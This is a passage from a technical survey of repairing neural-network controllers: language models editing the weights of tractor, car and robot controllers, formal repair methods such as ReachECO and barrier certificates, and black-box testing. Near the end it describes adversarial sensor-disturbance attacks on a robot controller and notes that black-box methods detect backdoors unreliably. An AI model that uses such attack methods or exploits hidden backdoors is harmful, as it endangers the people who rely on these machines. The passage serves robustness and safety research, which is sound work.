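The edit clearly worked on this task, but as Maier points out, it is one edit on one task. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) cites a later study in which Astra, again without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. The car's controller is about 50 times larger than the larger networks in that study, so it is hard to say how often a repair like this would succeed.

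Oksanen's own experiment ended on a real research tractor. A network with 253 weights had learned to steer a simulated tractor whose steering had a delay of 0.2 seconds and a further lag of 0.2 seconds. On the research tractor, the delay was 0.45 seconds and the lag 0.75 seconds. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each had to adapt the network to the slower steering. They received the plant's equations and some control theory, and could test their edits in 25 simulated evaluations.

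Both language models repaired the controller in a single session. Without the simulated evaluations, Fable's repairs worked only occasionally. Gradient descent produced a more accurate controller but needed far more simulation. The language models' controllers then steered the real tractor without anyone intervening, and their errors were about as large as those of pure pursuit, a standard steering rule. However, each model had only one repair session, and Oksanen also used those sessions to develop the prompt.

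One of the two models edited the trained network, while the other replaced it with its own design. Oksanen mentions a similar split in a study of game-playing networks, where Astra rebuilt the policy and Claude Opus 5.5 made small edits. A replacement may drive well, but it isn't a repair in the sense used here, and neither is a controller trained from scratch.

Even a small edit can undo a safety property. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), language models wrote policies for small decision problems, and a program called a model checker computed the exact probability that each policy met its requirement. In one run, the language model edited a policy to match a set of recommended actions more closely. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the policy no longer met its safety requirement, which a test of agreement alone would have missed.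 The language model fixed the policy after one round of feedback from the checker.

### Recurring failures in large robot controllers

Several groups soon tried the idea on robot foundation models, large networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Most used versions of π0.5, which has more than three billion weights. A language model can't read that many numbers, so it writes code to inspect selected parts of the network, and it tests its edits in a simulator.

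Coelho and Solowjow (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, chose five tasks in which a simulated two-armed robot kept failing in the same way. For each task, Claude Opus 5.5 looked for a pattern of internal activity that showed the robot was stuck. It then rewired two hidden units that were almost never active, one for each arm, to respond to this pattern by adding a corrective movement. For example, when the closed gripper hovers above a bell, the rewired units lower it. Each edit changed about 6,000 weights.

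| Task | Typical failure | Success before | Success after | Test scenes | Fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | Misses by a few centimetres, then freezes | 56.5% | 70.5% | 200 | 41 / 13 |
| Press a bell | Hovers above it | 87.3% | 96.7% | 300 | 29 / 1 |
| Put objects into a basket | Closes the gripper beside the object | 67.7% | 84.4% | 505 | 121 / 37 |
| Put a can into a pot | Grips the can too high | 38% | 41% | 200 | Not reported |
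| Turn a switch | Presses below it | No significant gain in early tests | – | – | – |

The three-point gain on the can task is too small to be statistically significant. On the basket task, the edit helped even though the network had already received 30,000 steps of fine-tuning.

The controls are good evidence that the corrective movements caused the gains. When Coelho and Solowjow tried equally large random changes instead, success did not reliably rise or fall. They also flipped the direction of the bell edit, which made the gripper go up instead of down. Hovering failures then rose from 4 to 19 in 100 scenes, and successes fell from 91 to 64. Reversing the basket edit cut successes from 70 to 34.

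The design resembles REASSURE's local patches, which correct a network's output only inside a faulty region, but it reuses idle units instead of adding new ones. There is no proof of where those units will switch on. In recorded runs of the basket task, the edit changed the arm's movements about 180 to 280 times more when the gripper was near an object than at any other stage. It still caused failures in 37 of about 340 scenes that had previously succeeded. Stranghöner and colleagues had already used idle units in *Repairing Robot Policies with Weight Space Programming* (2026). According to Coelho and Solowjow, Stranghöner's team wrote small controllers that depend on the robot's state into the unused units of policies trained by imitation.

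### Misread instructions

A robot can also fail because it misreads its instructions. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) describes a robot that turns on a stove when told to in the usual words, but picks up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source".

GPT-6 Astra traced such failures to the embedding table, where each word or piece of a word has a row of 2,048 numbers. It moved the rows of unfamiliar words, such as "cooker" and "basin", towards those of words from the usual instructions, such as "stove" and "bowl":

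new row = (1 − α)·old row + α·target row, with α between 0.5 and 1

In three sessions, Astra edited 18, 20 and 65 rows. Success on 765 reworded instructions that it had not seen rose from 86.3% to 89.4%, 88.0% and 92.0%, respectively. The 65-row edit fixed 48 cases and broke 4. Moving the same 65 rows by equal distances in random directions lowered success from 86.3% to 85.2%.

This edit also provably preserves old behaviour on instructions that contain none of the edited words. The network never reads the edited rows for these instructions, so the same images and instruction must produce the same action. In the tests, none of the 430 instructions without edited words changed from success to failure or the reverse. The proof does not cover other instructions that contain edited words.

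Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, dealt with a misreading that depends on a whole sentence. Told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", π0.5 usually dropped the cube before reaching the bowl. It did much better with "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl". A Claude Opus session built an edit that makes the network process the first sentence like the second:

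1. Record moments at which the robot lets go too early.
2. Replay them with the same images and different wordings until one wording removes the failure.
3. In each layer to be edited, record the internal inputs under the old wording (K) and the change in the layer's output that the better wording causes (V).
4. Compute a weight change that turns each input into the matching change in output.

The last step needs no training, because a formula gives the answer directly:

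ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the weight change from growing too large. On 128 new starts, the edit raised the number of successes from 27 to 106, fixing 81 cases and breaking 2. A random edit of the same size did not help. The edit also helped with two other tasks, although nobody had predicted which ones it would help.

On 64 of those starts, the edited network succeeded 50 times with the original instruction, while the unedited network succeeded 57 times with the better one. Someone who can change the instruction therefore doesn't need the edit. The edit is also large, changing 13.4% of the network's weights.

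### Edits that failed

Abbas and Seraj then gave seven fresh Claude Opus sessions one task each, without telling them about the successful edit. Four submitted the unedited network. The other three submitted edits, but only the one for the misread instruction produced a significant gain. In a separate study by the same researchers, GPT-6 Astra wrote four edits to help the robot stack blocks. All four failed a test of whether the network had kept its existing behaviour, and none clearly improved the stacking.

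Another edit, for stacking three cubes, mostly fixed the mistake it targeted but didn't clearly make the robot more successful. Claude had found that the robot sometimes closed its empty gripper above the stack, and the edit cut these cases from 73 to 5. On new starts, the robot succeeded 39 times out of 64, compared with 35 before the edit, a difference within the noise. The robot still couldn't place the third cube precisely enough.

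That noise is large enough that the same unedited network, run twice from the same 16 starts, succeeded 14 times and then 8 times. Abbas and Seraj estimate that rerunning an unchanged network flips about a third of the outcomes, and that a comparison on 32 starts can reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. Most of their checks for harm on other tasks used 32 starts or fewer, so they could easily have missed a moderate loss. Some of the "fixed" and "broken" scenes in other studies may also be due to chance, which makes random and reversed controls especially important.

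Astra often withheld an edit when it had nothing useful to offer. Zhang and colleagues report that in 13 further sessions on other robot problems, it declined to submit an edit 12 times, and the one edit it kept brought no significant gain.

Abbas and Seraj suggest editing a network when some input already makes it do the right thing, and training it when none does. The evidence fits this advice well for large networks, but the advice is too strict for small ones. Oksanen's two language models also wrote working tractor controllers into a network whose weights were all zero, so the entire skill came from their edits.

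### Bench the Weights

In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models can find and fix a fault, which individual successes don't show. They used 42 networks with up to 230 million weights. An AI agent had planted two or three faults in each network, for example by reordering hidden units or flipping signs. The faults affected at most 3% of the weights and could be reversed exactly.

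The language model being tested had 25 minutes and 50 forward passes, each of which ran the network on a batch of examples. It could edit up to 3% of the weights but couldn't compute gradients. Nobody told it that the network was damaged. It saw only the network's score and the original score, presented as that of another network with the same design. Faro and colleagues measured how much of the lost performance it restored:

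recovery = (repaired − damaged) / (original − damaged)

If the damage lowers accuracy from 71% to 12% and the repair brings it back to 49%, recovery is 37/59, or 63%.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, recovered 80% on average. A problem counts as solved if the model recovers at least 75%, and Astra solved 30 or 31 of the 42 problems, depending on the run. The second-best model, GPT-6.2 Sol, recovered 49%, and the other 17 recovered 38% or less. Progress has been fast. No model released before September solved more than one problem.

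Most models could find the faults. Of the 19 tested, 13 edited a damaged weight or named a damaged layer in at least two-thirds of their attempts. The most common failure was making a correct edit and then undoing it. In 85% of these cases, the score had not improved after the edit, because the faults were designed so that fixing one would recover less than 20% of the loss. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol kept about half of the edits that did not immediately improve the score, while most other models kept a quarter to a third.

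The time limit also held many models back. On nine of the problems, Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% in 25 minutes and 83% in two hours, and GPT-6.2 Sol improved from 50% to 65% with the extra time. An engineer repairing a controller would rarely have to stop after 25 minutes, so the longer runs probably better reflect how the models would perform in practice.

Planted faults, however, are easier to repair than most faults that a controller learns in training. As in the ContrRep experiments, undoing the damage is always a possible repair, and in this benchmark the original score also shows how much there is to gain. The toy braking controller has no correct earlier version to restore. Learned faults may also be spread over far more than 3% of the weights. The lesson about keeping edits that don't help at first may not apply to an ordinary controller, where such an edit may be wrong. The benchmark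 also includes no controllers, only networks that handle language, images, sound and scientific data.

### Understanding or search?

In the most widely discussed result in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Before the edit, the small model often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Takehi and colleagues present the edit as a case of a language model reasoning about weights, but the published logs show a good deal of trial and error.

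Barry (2026) went through those logs in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* In about 15 minutes, Astra found a direction in the network's internal activity that marks repetition. It then spent about eight hours choosing which weights to change and by how much. Barry replaced that search with a linear program, whose constraints require the edit to push repetitive text away from the direction by at least a set amount and to leave normal text almost unchanged.

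| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | Mathematics score in Barry's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 7.0% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% |
| Linear program, direction from a simple repetition detector | 16,271 | 47.8% |

The linear program took about a minute to find each solution. However, both versions edited the two layers that Astra had chosen, so Barry's method depends partly on Astra's diagnosis. Astra had some help with that diagnosis, because the prompt had mentioned repetition as a possible problem. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) points this out, and also shows that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a network's internal activity in a chosen direction.

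A much simpler remedy was to switch off the model's "thinking" mode. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scores between 44% and 52% with the mode off, which is the default. Luck may also have played a part, since Astra had only one run at each budget of forward passes. Maier points out that the run with 25 passes reached only 14.1%.

Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a skilled human researcher could have done everything in the original experiments. This is a fair reply to the larger claims about superhuman ability, but it matters less for repair, because a method that does a specialist's work in a few hours would still be useful to an engineer.

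Honnibal's criticism is more relevant to controllers. The original experiments use one name for two techniques. In some, Astra read raw weights with no tools, and in others, including the one on Qwen, it wrote and ran Python code. Success with code doesn't show that Astra can work from raw weights alone. In the car repair, Astra had no tools and couldn't search by testing candidates, so the linear-program result does little to explain its success. The robot edits fall between the two groups. Claude's hammer edit worked only on the fourth attempt, after the first three barely changed the robot's movements or caused new misses.

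If an edit comes from trial and error, the trials are the main reason to trust it, and they may not cover the situations that matter. A sound explanation of what the edit does could justify more confidence. With the embedding rows, for example, we can tell from the network's structure which instructions the edit can't affect.

### What the language model needs to see and run

These repairs all required read and write access to the weights, and most also required running the network, but none required the original training data or new demonstrations.

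| Repair | Information besides the weights | Runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Car controller | A recording of one failed episode | None |
| Tractor controller | The plant's equations and some control theory | 25 simulated evaluations |
| Coelho and Solowjow | Internal activity and exact simulator measurements | Repeated tests in a simulator |
| Zhang and colleagues | Results of practice runs | 50 batches of simulated runs or replays |
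| Abbas and Seraj, seven separate sessions | Internal activity at recorded decisions | 96 practice episodes per session |
| Bench the Weights | Practice examples, separate from the hidden test set, and a target score | 50 forward passes |

The small numbers of forward passes and requests can be misleading, since each may cover a whole batch of inputs. The final tests also took hundreds more runs on each robot task. As with search-based repair, a provider's fine-tuning service would not be enough.

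Part of the diagnosis can be done without access to the weights. Abbas and Seraj found the better wording by changing the instruction and watching what the robot did, which requires only inputs and outputs. They needed full access to the network to write the effect of that wording into it.

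## Why is a controller in a feedback loop harder to repair than a classifier?

When a classifier mislabels an image, the wrong label is the output that a repair has to change. A controller's mistake may do no visible harm until many steps later, when no action can help any more, so an engineer has to work out which earlier actions to change. Changing them takes the machine into states it didn't visit before, where the controller may fail in a new way.

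The toy braking controller shows the problem when it drives a car. Suppose that full braking, a command of 1, reduces the car's speed by 1 unit per second, so a car at speed v needs a distance of v²/2 to stop under full braking. The version of the controller with weights (1.6, −1.2, 0) provably brakes at 0.8 or more at every distance up to 0.5. The car approaches at a speed of about 1.26 and therefore needs a distance of 0.8 to stop.

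| Distance x | Brake command | Distance needed to stop under full braking | Room to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.39 | −0.14 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

The car hit the obstacle at a speed of 0.55, although the controller never broke its braking rule. Once the car was closer than 0.75, even full braking could not have prevented the collision. The commands that needed changing came earlier, at distances where the rule doesn't apply.

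Even with an exact simulator, it can be hard to tell which actions caused a failure. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried to do this for one failed run of Mountain Car, in which the car had to reach the hilltop in under 110 steps. They divided the possible states into 252 cells and treated the controller as a table with one output per cell. They tried random tables until one got the car up the hill, then moved its entries back towards the original outputs for as long as the car still succeeded. One search ended with 153 cells that still differed from the original. Not all of those changes can have been necessary, because a run of fewer than 110 steps can't pass through 153 cells. A search that starts from a random table can also miss a much smaller repair.

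### When it is already too late

The losing set contains every state from which no sequence of actions can avoid a later violation. For the toy car, a state consists of a distance and a speed, and the losing set contains all states in which x is less than v²/2. Kresse and colleagues use the same formula for a cruise-control problem in which the lead car drives at a constant speed. If p is the gap and v is the speed at which the cars approach each other, a collision is avoidable only if

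p > v² / (2 · 100)

At an approach speed of 30 metres per second, the gap must be more than 4.5 metres. This assumes a maximum braking of 100 metres per second squared, about ten times what a real car can manage. With realistic brakes, the limit would be about 45 metres.

An engineer who knows the losing set can replace the requirement on the whole loop with a requirement on each action. In every state outside the losing set, the controller must choose an action that causes no immediate violation and keeps the next state outside the set. This requirement concerns the controller's inputs and outputs, so provable methods for editing weights can enforce it.

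The hard part is finding the losing set. For a car on a straight road, school physics gives a formula for it, but most machines have no such formula. No algorithm can always decide whether a sufficiently general system will reach a given state. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) explains that these systems can imitate a simple computer with two counters, and no program can predict what every such computer will do.

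### Reachable sets and barrier certificates

The reachable set contains every state the closed loop can reach from a chosen set of starting states. There are infinitely many starting states, so a verifier groups them into boxes. For each box, it calculates where the controller's action could take those states by the next step and which states they could pass through on the way. The exact set of these states is usually too complicated to compute, so the verifier encloses it in a larger box. A safe controller can therefore fail certification because the larger box includes unsafe states that the loop never reaches.

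These overestimates build up from step to step. In an example by Tian and colleagues with two state variables, an existing verifier approximated the controller's action to within ±0.98 at the third step and ±4.47 at the fourth. Its approximation of the plant was much tighter, within ±0.17 and ±0.46 at the same steps, so most of the error came from the network. Tian and colleagues therefore train networks that output the same action for every state within a cell of a fixed grid, which lets the verifier look up the action instead of approximating it.

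A barrier certificate proves safety without following runs. It is a function B like the one that Yu and colleagues use in retraining, but Lv and colleagues reverse the signs and let time move in steps. If s is a state and s′ is the next state under the controller, their three conditions are:

- B(s) ≤ 0 at every starting state
- B(s) > 0 at every unsafe state
- B(s′) ≤ λ·B(s) at every state that is not unsafe, for a fixed λ between 0 and 1

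Here B has to stay at or below zero throughout a run. For the toy car, a natural candidate is B = v²/2 − x, the distance needed to stop minus the distance left. A controller that always brakes fully keeps B constant, so it meets the third condition with λ = 1. The controller in the table doesn't meet that condition, because B rises from −0.20 to 0.15 and the car crashes. B also rises from −0.5 to about −0.15 when the car arrives at a speed of 1, but that car stops in time. The controller is safe for slower cars, and although this B can't be used to prove that, a different function might work.

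### How ReachECO finds a repair

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO (November 2026), uses a failed reachability analysis to work out what to change. It is designed for controllers that, like those of Tian and colleagues, have one fixed action for each cell of a grid. The experiments use differentiable weightless controllers, which learn by gradient descent but can then run as a circuit of small lookup tables. The repair has six steps:

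1. Move the boxes of reachable states forward one step at a time, splitting them where they cross from one cell into another.
2. Stop at any box where the controller's action leads to an unsafe state or a known losing state.
3. Try other actions in that box. If none works, go back one step and look for an action that can be followed by safe actions for one step longer.
4. Store all the safe continuations found as a constraint on the controller.
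5. Use a constraint solver to choose one action per cell so that all the constraints hold, preferring actions close to the original ones.
6. Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

On the toy car's run, the search would start from the collision and work backwards. Full braking fails at x = 0.25, where the car needs 0.39 to stop, and at 0.5, where it needs 0.60. At 0.75, the car would stop only as it touched the obstacle. Full braking works at 0.9, where the car needs 0.79. ReachECO can also add the states it has abandoned to its list of losing states, so that later searches don't explore them again.

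The constraint solver is necessary because repairs for different failures can conflict. The toy controller takes only the distance as input, so a command to brake fully at 0.9 also applies to slow cars, which would then stop far from the obstacle. If the specification also forbade stopping far away, one cell would need two different actions. When constraints conflict, ReachECO searches earlier steps for a way to prevent one of the failures. If no earlier steps remain, it returns "unknown".

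The finished repair is a list of cells, each with a correction. A small added circuit detects when the state is in one of these cells and adds that cell's correction to the output. In every other cell, the output does not change. The repair resembles REASSURE's local patches, but without a band around the repaired region where the effect fades out.

### What the theorems assume

The soundness theorem states that any controller ReachECO returns is safe from all the chosen starting states. The guarantee lasts for a fixed number of steps, or forever if the analysis reaches a step that adds no new states. The guarantee holds only if the model of the plant is accurate enough for the boxes to contain every state the real plant could reach. If a wet road makes the brakes weaker than the model allows, the proof doesn't apply.

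The termination theorem shows that ReachECO eventually stops if the numbers of cells, actions, steps and starting boxes are finite and the constraint solver always finds a joint repair when one exists. Nobody has proved in general that retraining a neural network on counterexamples eventually stops.

ReachECO is complete if it returns a safe controller whenever some controller on the same grid would pass the verifier's checks. This requires the search to try every possible action, which Kresse and colleagues call "largely aspirational". A weaker version requires only that the search try the actions of one controller that would pass. Neither version covers a repair that is safe in reality but that the verifier can't confirm because its boxes are too coarse.

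### Results on cruise control

Kresse and colleagues trained five cruise controllers and tested each in 1,000 simulated runs. Between 12.2% and 33.4% of the runs ended in a collision, depending on the controller. After the repair, none did. The proof covers an unlimited time and about 96% of the starting states in which the cars are approaching each other and a collision is still avoidable, up to a maximum gap. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, and about a third of that gain comes from avoiding the 2,000-point penalty for each collision.

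Knowing more about the losing set made the repair much faster. These are the average times for starting gaps of up to 30 metres:

| Information about the losing set | Time |
|---|---|
| Only the unsafe states | 163 s |
| Losing states added during the repair | 29 s |
| Part of the losing set computed in advance as well | 11 s |
| The exact losing set | 3 s |

With gaps of up to 100 metres, the search sometimes had to extend 11 or more steps ahead. Trying 11 actions at each step was then infeasible, since 11 steps allow about 285 billion sequences. ReachECO could still repair these controllers if it had the exact losing set, or if full braking was the only alternative action it tried. An engineer who knows a good emergency action can therefore avoid most of the search.

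The table compares ReachECO with other methods on the larger problem, some of which work on an ordinary ReLU network instead of a weightless controller. The last column gives the average change in the output, which ranges from −1 to 1.

| Method | Losing set known? | Proved safe? | Time | States with a changed output | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
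| Supervised fine-tuning, weightless controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE, ReLU network | Yes | Not checked | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, full braking only | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym, ReLU network | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

In supervised fine-tuning, a verifier finds states where the controller fails, and the controller is trained to brake fully in those states while imitating its old actions on 100,000 safe examples. This process repeats until the verifier finds no more failures. It worked on both kinds of controller, so retraining can end in a proof if a verifier supplies the failures and someone knows the right action for them.

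Fine-tuning changed the output in far more states than ReachECO did, but this count includes any difference of more than a millionth, and almost any change to shared weights causes differences that small. The average size of the change is a fairer measure. On average, fine-tuning the ReLU network changed its behaviour no more than ReachECO changed the weightless controllers, whereas fine-tuning the weightless controllers changed them nine times as much.

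REASSURE made the smallest changes, but the verifier doesn't support the patched network, so there is no proof that the repair worked. It also had fewer crashes to fix, because the ReLU network crashed in 12.7% of runs before repair, compared with an average of 24.6% for the weightless controllers.

STLGym retrains the controller with a reward based on the robustness score. Kresse and colleagues ran it five times, using as many training steps as the original training. They tested ten versions of the controller from each run on starting states close to the losing set, and every version crashed at least once. In some runs, the reward also fell substantially.

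### Docking a spacecraft and steering past obstacles

In the docking task, a spacecraft must approach a dock without exceeding a speed limit that falls with distance, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.2 at the dock. The analysis has to follow the spacecraft for more than 850 steps. In the 2025 verification competition, no tool could prove safety for the whole starting region, even in a shorter version of this task. ReachECO certified three controllers from a larger starting region, taking 15 to 65 minutes for each. However, Kresse and colleagues had trained these controllers in a form that is easier to verify, and they did not certify the competition's own controller.

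One controller passed without any changes, and another needed changes in five cells. The third had been safe in only 75.9% of test runs from the starting region. ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. But each changed cell needs its own circuitry to recognise it, so this very small change in behaviour nearly doubled the size of the circuit, adding about 6,400 lookup tables to the original 6,900 or so.

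The safety of the controller that passed unchanged also depends on where it starts. It was safe in every test run from the certified region. The proof doesn't cover starts on a circle 130 metres from the dock, and the controller broke the speed limit in 4.4% of runs from there.

In the third task, Car2D, a car has to steer past two obstacles. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 sampled runs, but the analysis found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 of about 40,000 cells, some of which the sampled runs almost never entered. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the sampling missed rare collisions or the analysis was too cautious. A failure that happens once in 2,000 runs would probably not show up in 1,000. If the analysis was too cautious, the changes prevented no real collisions and were needed only for the proof.

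### Repairing a certificate after an obstacle appears

A new obstacle can also invalidate a controller's proof. Lv and colleagues' local repair method (November 2026) handles this case by drawing a box around the obstacle and keeping the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, it tries up to three stages, each of which may change more than the one before.

| Stage | What may change inside the box | Obstacles resolved at this stage |
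|---|---|---|
| I | The last layer of the certificate network | 15 of 20 |
| II | The last layer of the certificate network, and the controller | 3 of 20 |
| III | Both networks, retrained within the box | 2 of 20 |

Stage I solves a linear program, as last-layer repair of a controller does, but for the certificate's weights. The program imposes the three conditions at grid points, with margins that cover the states in between. Stage II keeps solving the linear program while gradient descent adjusts the controller to reduce the remaining violations. Finally, the method checks every crossing into or out of the box, because a run could otherwise go from a state with B below zero to one with B above zero at the switch between the two certificates.

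In all four benchmarks, Stage I alone was not enough for the first of the five obstacles. It was usually enough for later ones because the method started from the local controller and certificate it had made for the previous obstacle. When the method started from the original certificate instead, Stages I and II timed out on every obstacle in two of the benchmarks. Every repair attempt failed when the box was 60% of its default size, and repair usually took longer when the box was larger than the default.

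Repairs took 98 seconds on average, but the slowest took over 15 minutes. Retraining both networks from scratch succeeded for only 3 of the 20 obstacles within the two-hour limit. The reported 17.3-fold speed-up is therefore an average of three ratios, about 22, 26 and 3.5. The 16.2% loss of reward is hard to interpret, because any safe controller would have to avoid the new obstacles and might lose some reward by doing so.

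The method assumes that the machine has the obstacle's exact position and that the plant behaves as modelled. Lv and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacle or the margins to allow for errors, but this requires knowing how large the errors can be.

### The access that closed-loop proofs need

Both methods require the controller's exact action in every relevant state and a sound model of the plant. For most networks, determining those actions requires the weights, because a finite number of queries leaves the actions between the queried states unknown. Controllers trained on a grid are an exception. Tian and colleagues' verifier, BBReach, feeds each grid cell to the network and records the action, so it doesn't need the weights. It does need the grid, which the supplier of a sealed controller would have to disclose.

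The plant's equations are just as important. Without them, Yu and colleagues can only test a barrier function at states they have observed. In one of their experiments, a controller that steers a ship among 32 others was already safe almost all the time, but its barrier function often violated the conditions. They retrained only the barrier function, using 15,000 simulated runs and then 20,000 more. This sharply reduced the number of violations but did not produce a proof.

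Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues used only the controller's inputs and outputs and an exact simulator to find actions that would have rescued their failed run. They didn't need the controller's weights or a formal proof method. However, the corrections apply only to that run's starting state, and someone would still have to build them into a controller.

These requirements restrict the proofs to small problems. In Kresse and colleagues' experiments, the state consists of two numbers for cruise control and four for each of the other two tasks. The docking controller's grid has about 690 million cells, and a fifth variable at the same resolution would raise that to over 100 billion. ReachECO examines only the cells that its boxes enter, but their number also tends to grow quickly with each added variable. The robot controllers that language models edited are far too large for such proofs, since they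 read camera images and have billions of weights.

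## Which repair steps become impossible when only inputs and outputs are visible?

Wang and colleagues found that retraining and white-box repair "have limited applicability for black-box policies", so they built MORTAR, which corrects a controller's actions while the machine is running. Black-box access makes some repair steps impossible but barely affects others. The table covers each step separately, using the levels of access defined at the beginning.

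| Repair step | Access it needs | What remains with inputs and outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | Watching the controller, or querying it for a deliberate search | All of it, but the search is often slower or weaker |
| Obtaining correct actions | A simulator that accepts replacement commands, or someone who knows the right action | All of it |
| Computing gradients | Reading the weights | Estimates of how the output responds to each input, but not to each weight |
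| Locating the fault | Querying to find the inputs that fail, reading the weights to find the units responsible | The failing inputs and the moments at which a run goes wrong |
| Changing the weights | A fine-tuning service, the training pipeline or write access | Nothing |
| Proving the result | Reading the weights, and knowing the plant's equations if the proof covers whole runs | Proof that a failure exists, but usually only test results for safety |

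The simulator doesn't need access to the network's internals, so even a sealed unit can drive a simulated car if someone connects its inputs and outputs to the simulator.

### Finding failures from outside

Suppose the toy braking controller is in a sealed box. An engineer enters a distance of 0 and gets a command of 1, which is fine, then enters 0.5 and gets 0.5, which is too weak. Halving the interval gives these results:

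- 0.25 returns 0.75, too weak
- 0.125 returns 0.875, strong enough
- 0.1875 returns about 0.81, strong enough
- 0.21875 returns about 0.78, too weak

After six queries, the engineer knows that the braking becomes too weak at a distance between 0.1875 and 0.21875. Someone who can read the weights can calculate the exact distance, 0.2, without any queries. The halving method also assumes that the command crosses 0.8 only once. Without that assumption, another failure could lie between any two tested distances.

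Each failing query proves that the controller breaks its rule. Proving that a controller never breaks its rule is much harder, because the proof must also cover the distances nobody tried.

Regulators often can't see inside a robot's controller. In *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025), the regulator instead records a set of runs and calculates a robustness score for each run and each rule. The regulator then looks at the total score, the worst score and the average score of the failing runs. If all three are strongly negative, the controller breaks the rule often or badly, and the regulator recommends improving the controller. If the worst score is far below that average, the regulator recommends looking into rare cases.

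The designers, who have access to the controller, make the repairs. They changed the reward and retrained controllers for a racing game and a small mobile robot. The rate at which runs satisfied the six rules rose by 43.8% on average, but the worst violation became less severe for only three of the rules. Designers can therefore use observed runs to decide what to work on, but the regulator could not have made any of these improvements alone. Sakano and colleagues also leave open how to choose runs that would expose rare failures.

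### How much weaker the search becomes

A search without access to the controller can miss failures that a better-informed search would find. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. They slightly disturbed the sensor readings of a small robot as it drove around an indoor track, and scored each drive by the share of its 300 steps in which the robot broke a speed or turning limit or had already left the track.

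| Test | With the controller's gradients | Without access to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances meant to change the robot's actions as much as possible | 83.9% | 34.7% |
| Disturbances meant to lead to unsafe states | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| Random disturbances | – | 8.0% |
| No disturbance | – | 9.0% |

Losing access more than halved the effect of the test that only tried to change the robot's actions. The test aimed at unsafe states lost much less, and that difference could be due to chance, since there were only five drives with access and 19 without. Without access, both tests used the gradients of a substitute controller that the researchers had trained, partly on recordings of safe driving.

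Random disturbances never pushed the robot off the track in five drives, so an engineer who tried nothing else might have concluded that the controller was robust. The test aimed at unsafe states, which also had no access, drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 drives. The quality of the search can therefore matter as much as access. In simulations, too, the researchers' method without access did more damage than random disturbances in 12 of 15 settings, and in seven of those it also beat two tests that used the controller's own estimates of future reward and danger.

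The simulations also show why an outside tester should measure safety directly. In one driving task, the disturbances raised the average number of speeding violations per run from 0.01 to about 12 but lowered the reward by only about 4%, so a tester who saw only the reward would have noticed little change.

Some faults are harder still to find from outside. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier evidence that black-box methods are unreliable for detecting backdoors.

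### Estimating gradients by queries

An engineer who can't read the weights can still estimate how the output responds to an input. The method, called finite differences, is to nudge the input slightly in both directions and compare the outputs. For a controller f with several inputs, the slope with respect to input number i is approximately

∂f/∂x_i ≈ [ f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i) ] / (2h)

where h is a small step and e_i means that only input i changes. On the toy controller at x = 0.4 with h = 0.01, the outputs are 0.59 and 0.61, so the estimate is (0.59 − 0.61)/0.02 = −1. This is exactly right, and it tells the engineer that braking gets weaker as the distance grows.

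The estimate can be wrong at a switching point. At x = 1, the same step gives (0 − 0.01)/0.02 = −0.5, although the true slope is −1 on one side and 0 on the other. Rounding also causes errors. If the sealed unit reports its output to one decimal place, both queries near x = 0.4 return 0.6 and the estimated slope is 0. A larger step of 0.1 gives −1 again but is more likely to straddle a switching point.

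The main cost is the number of queries, because each input needs its own pair.

| Controller | Inputs | Queries for one gradient | Time at ten queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy braking controller | 1 | 2 | 0.2 seconds |
| Cruise controller from the verification competition | 5 | 10 | 1 second |
| Fan and colleagues' track robot | 130 | 260 | 26 seconds |
| A controller reading one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 301,056 | More than 8 hours |

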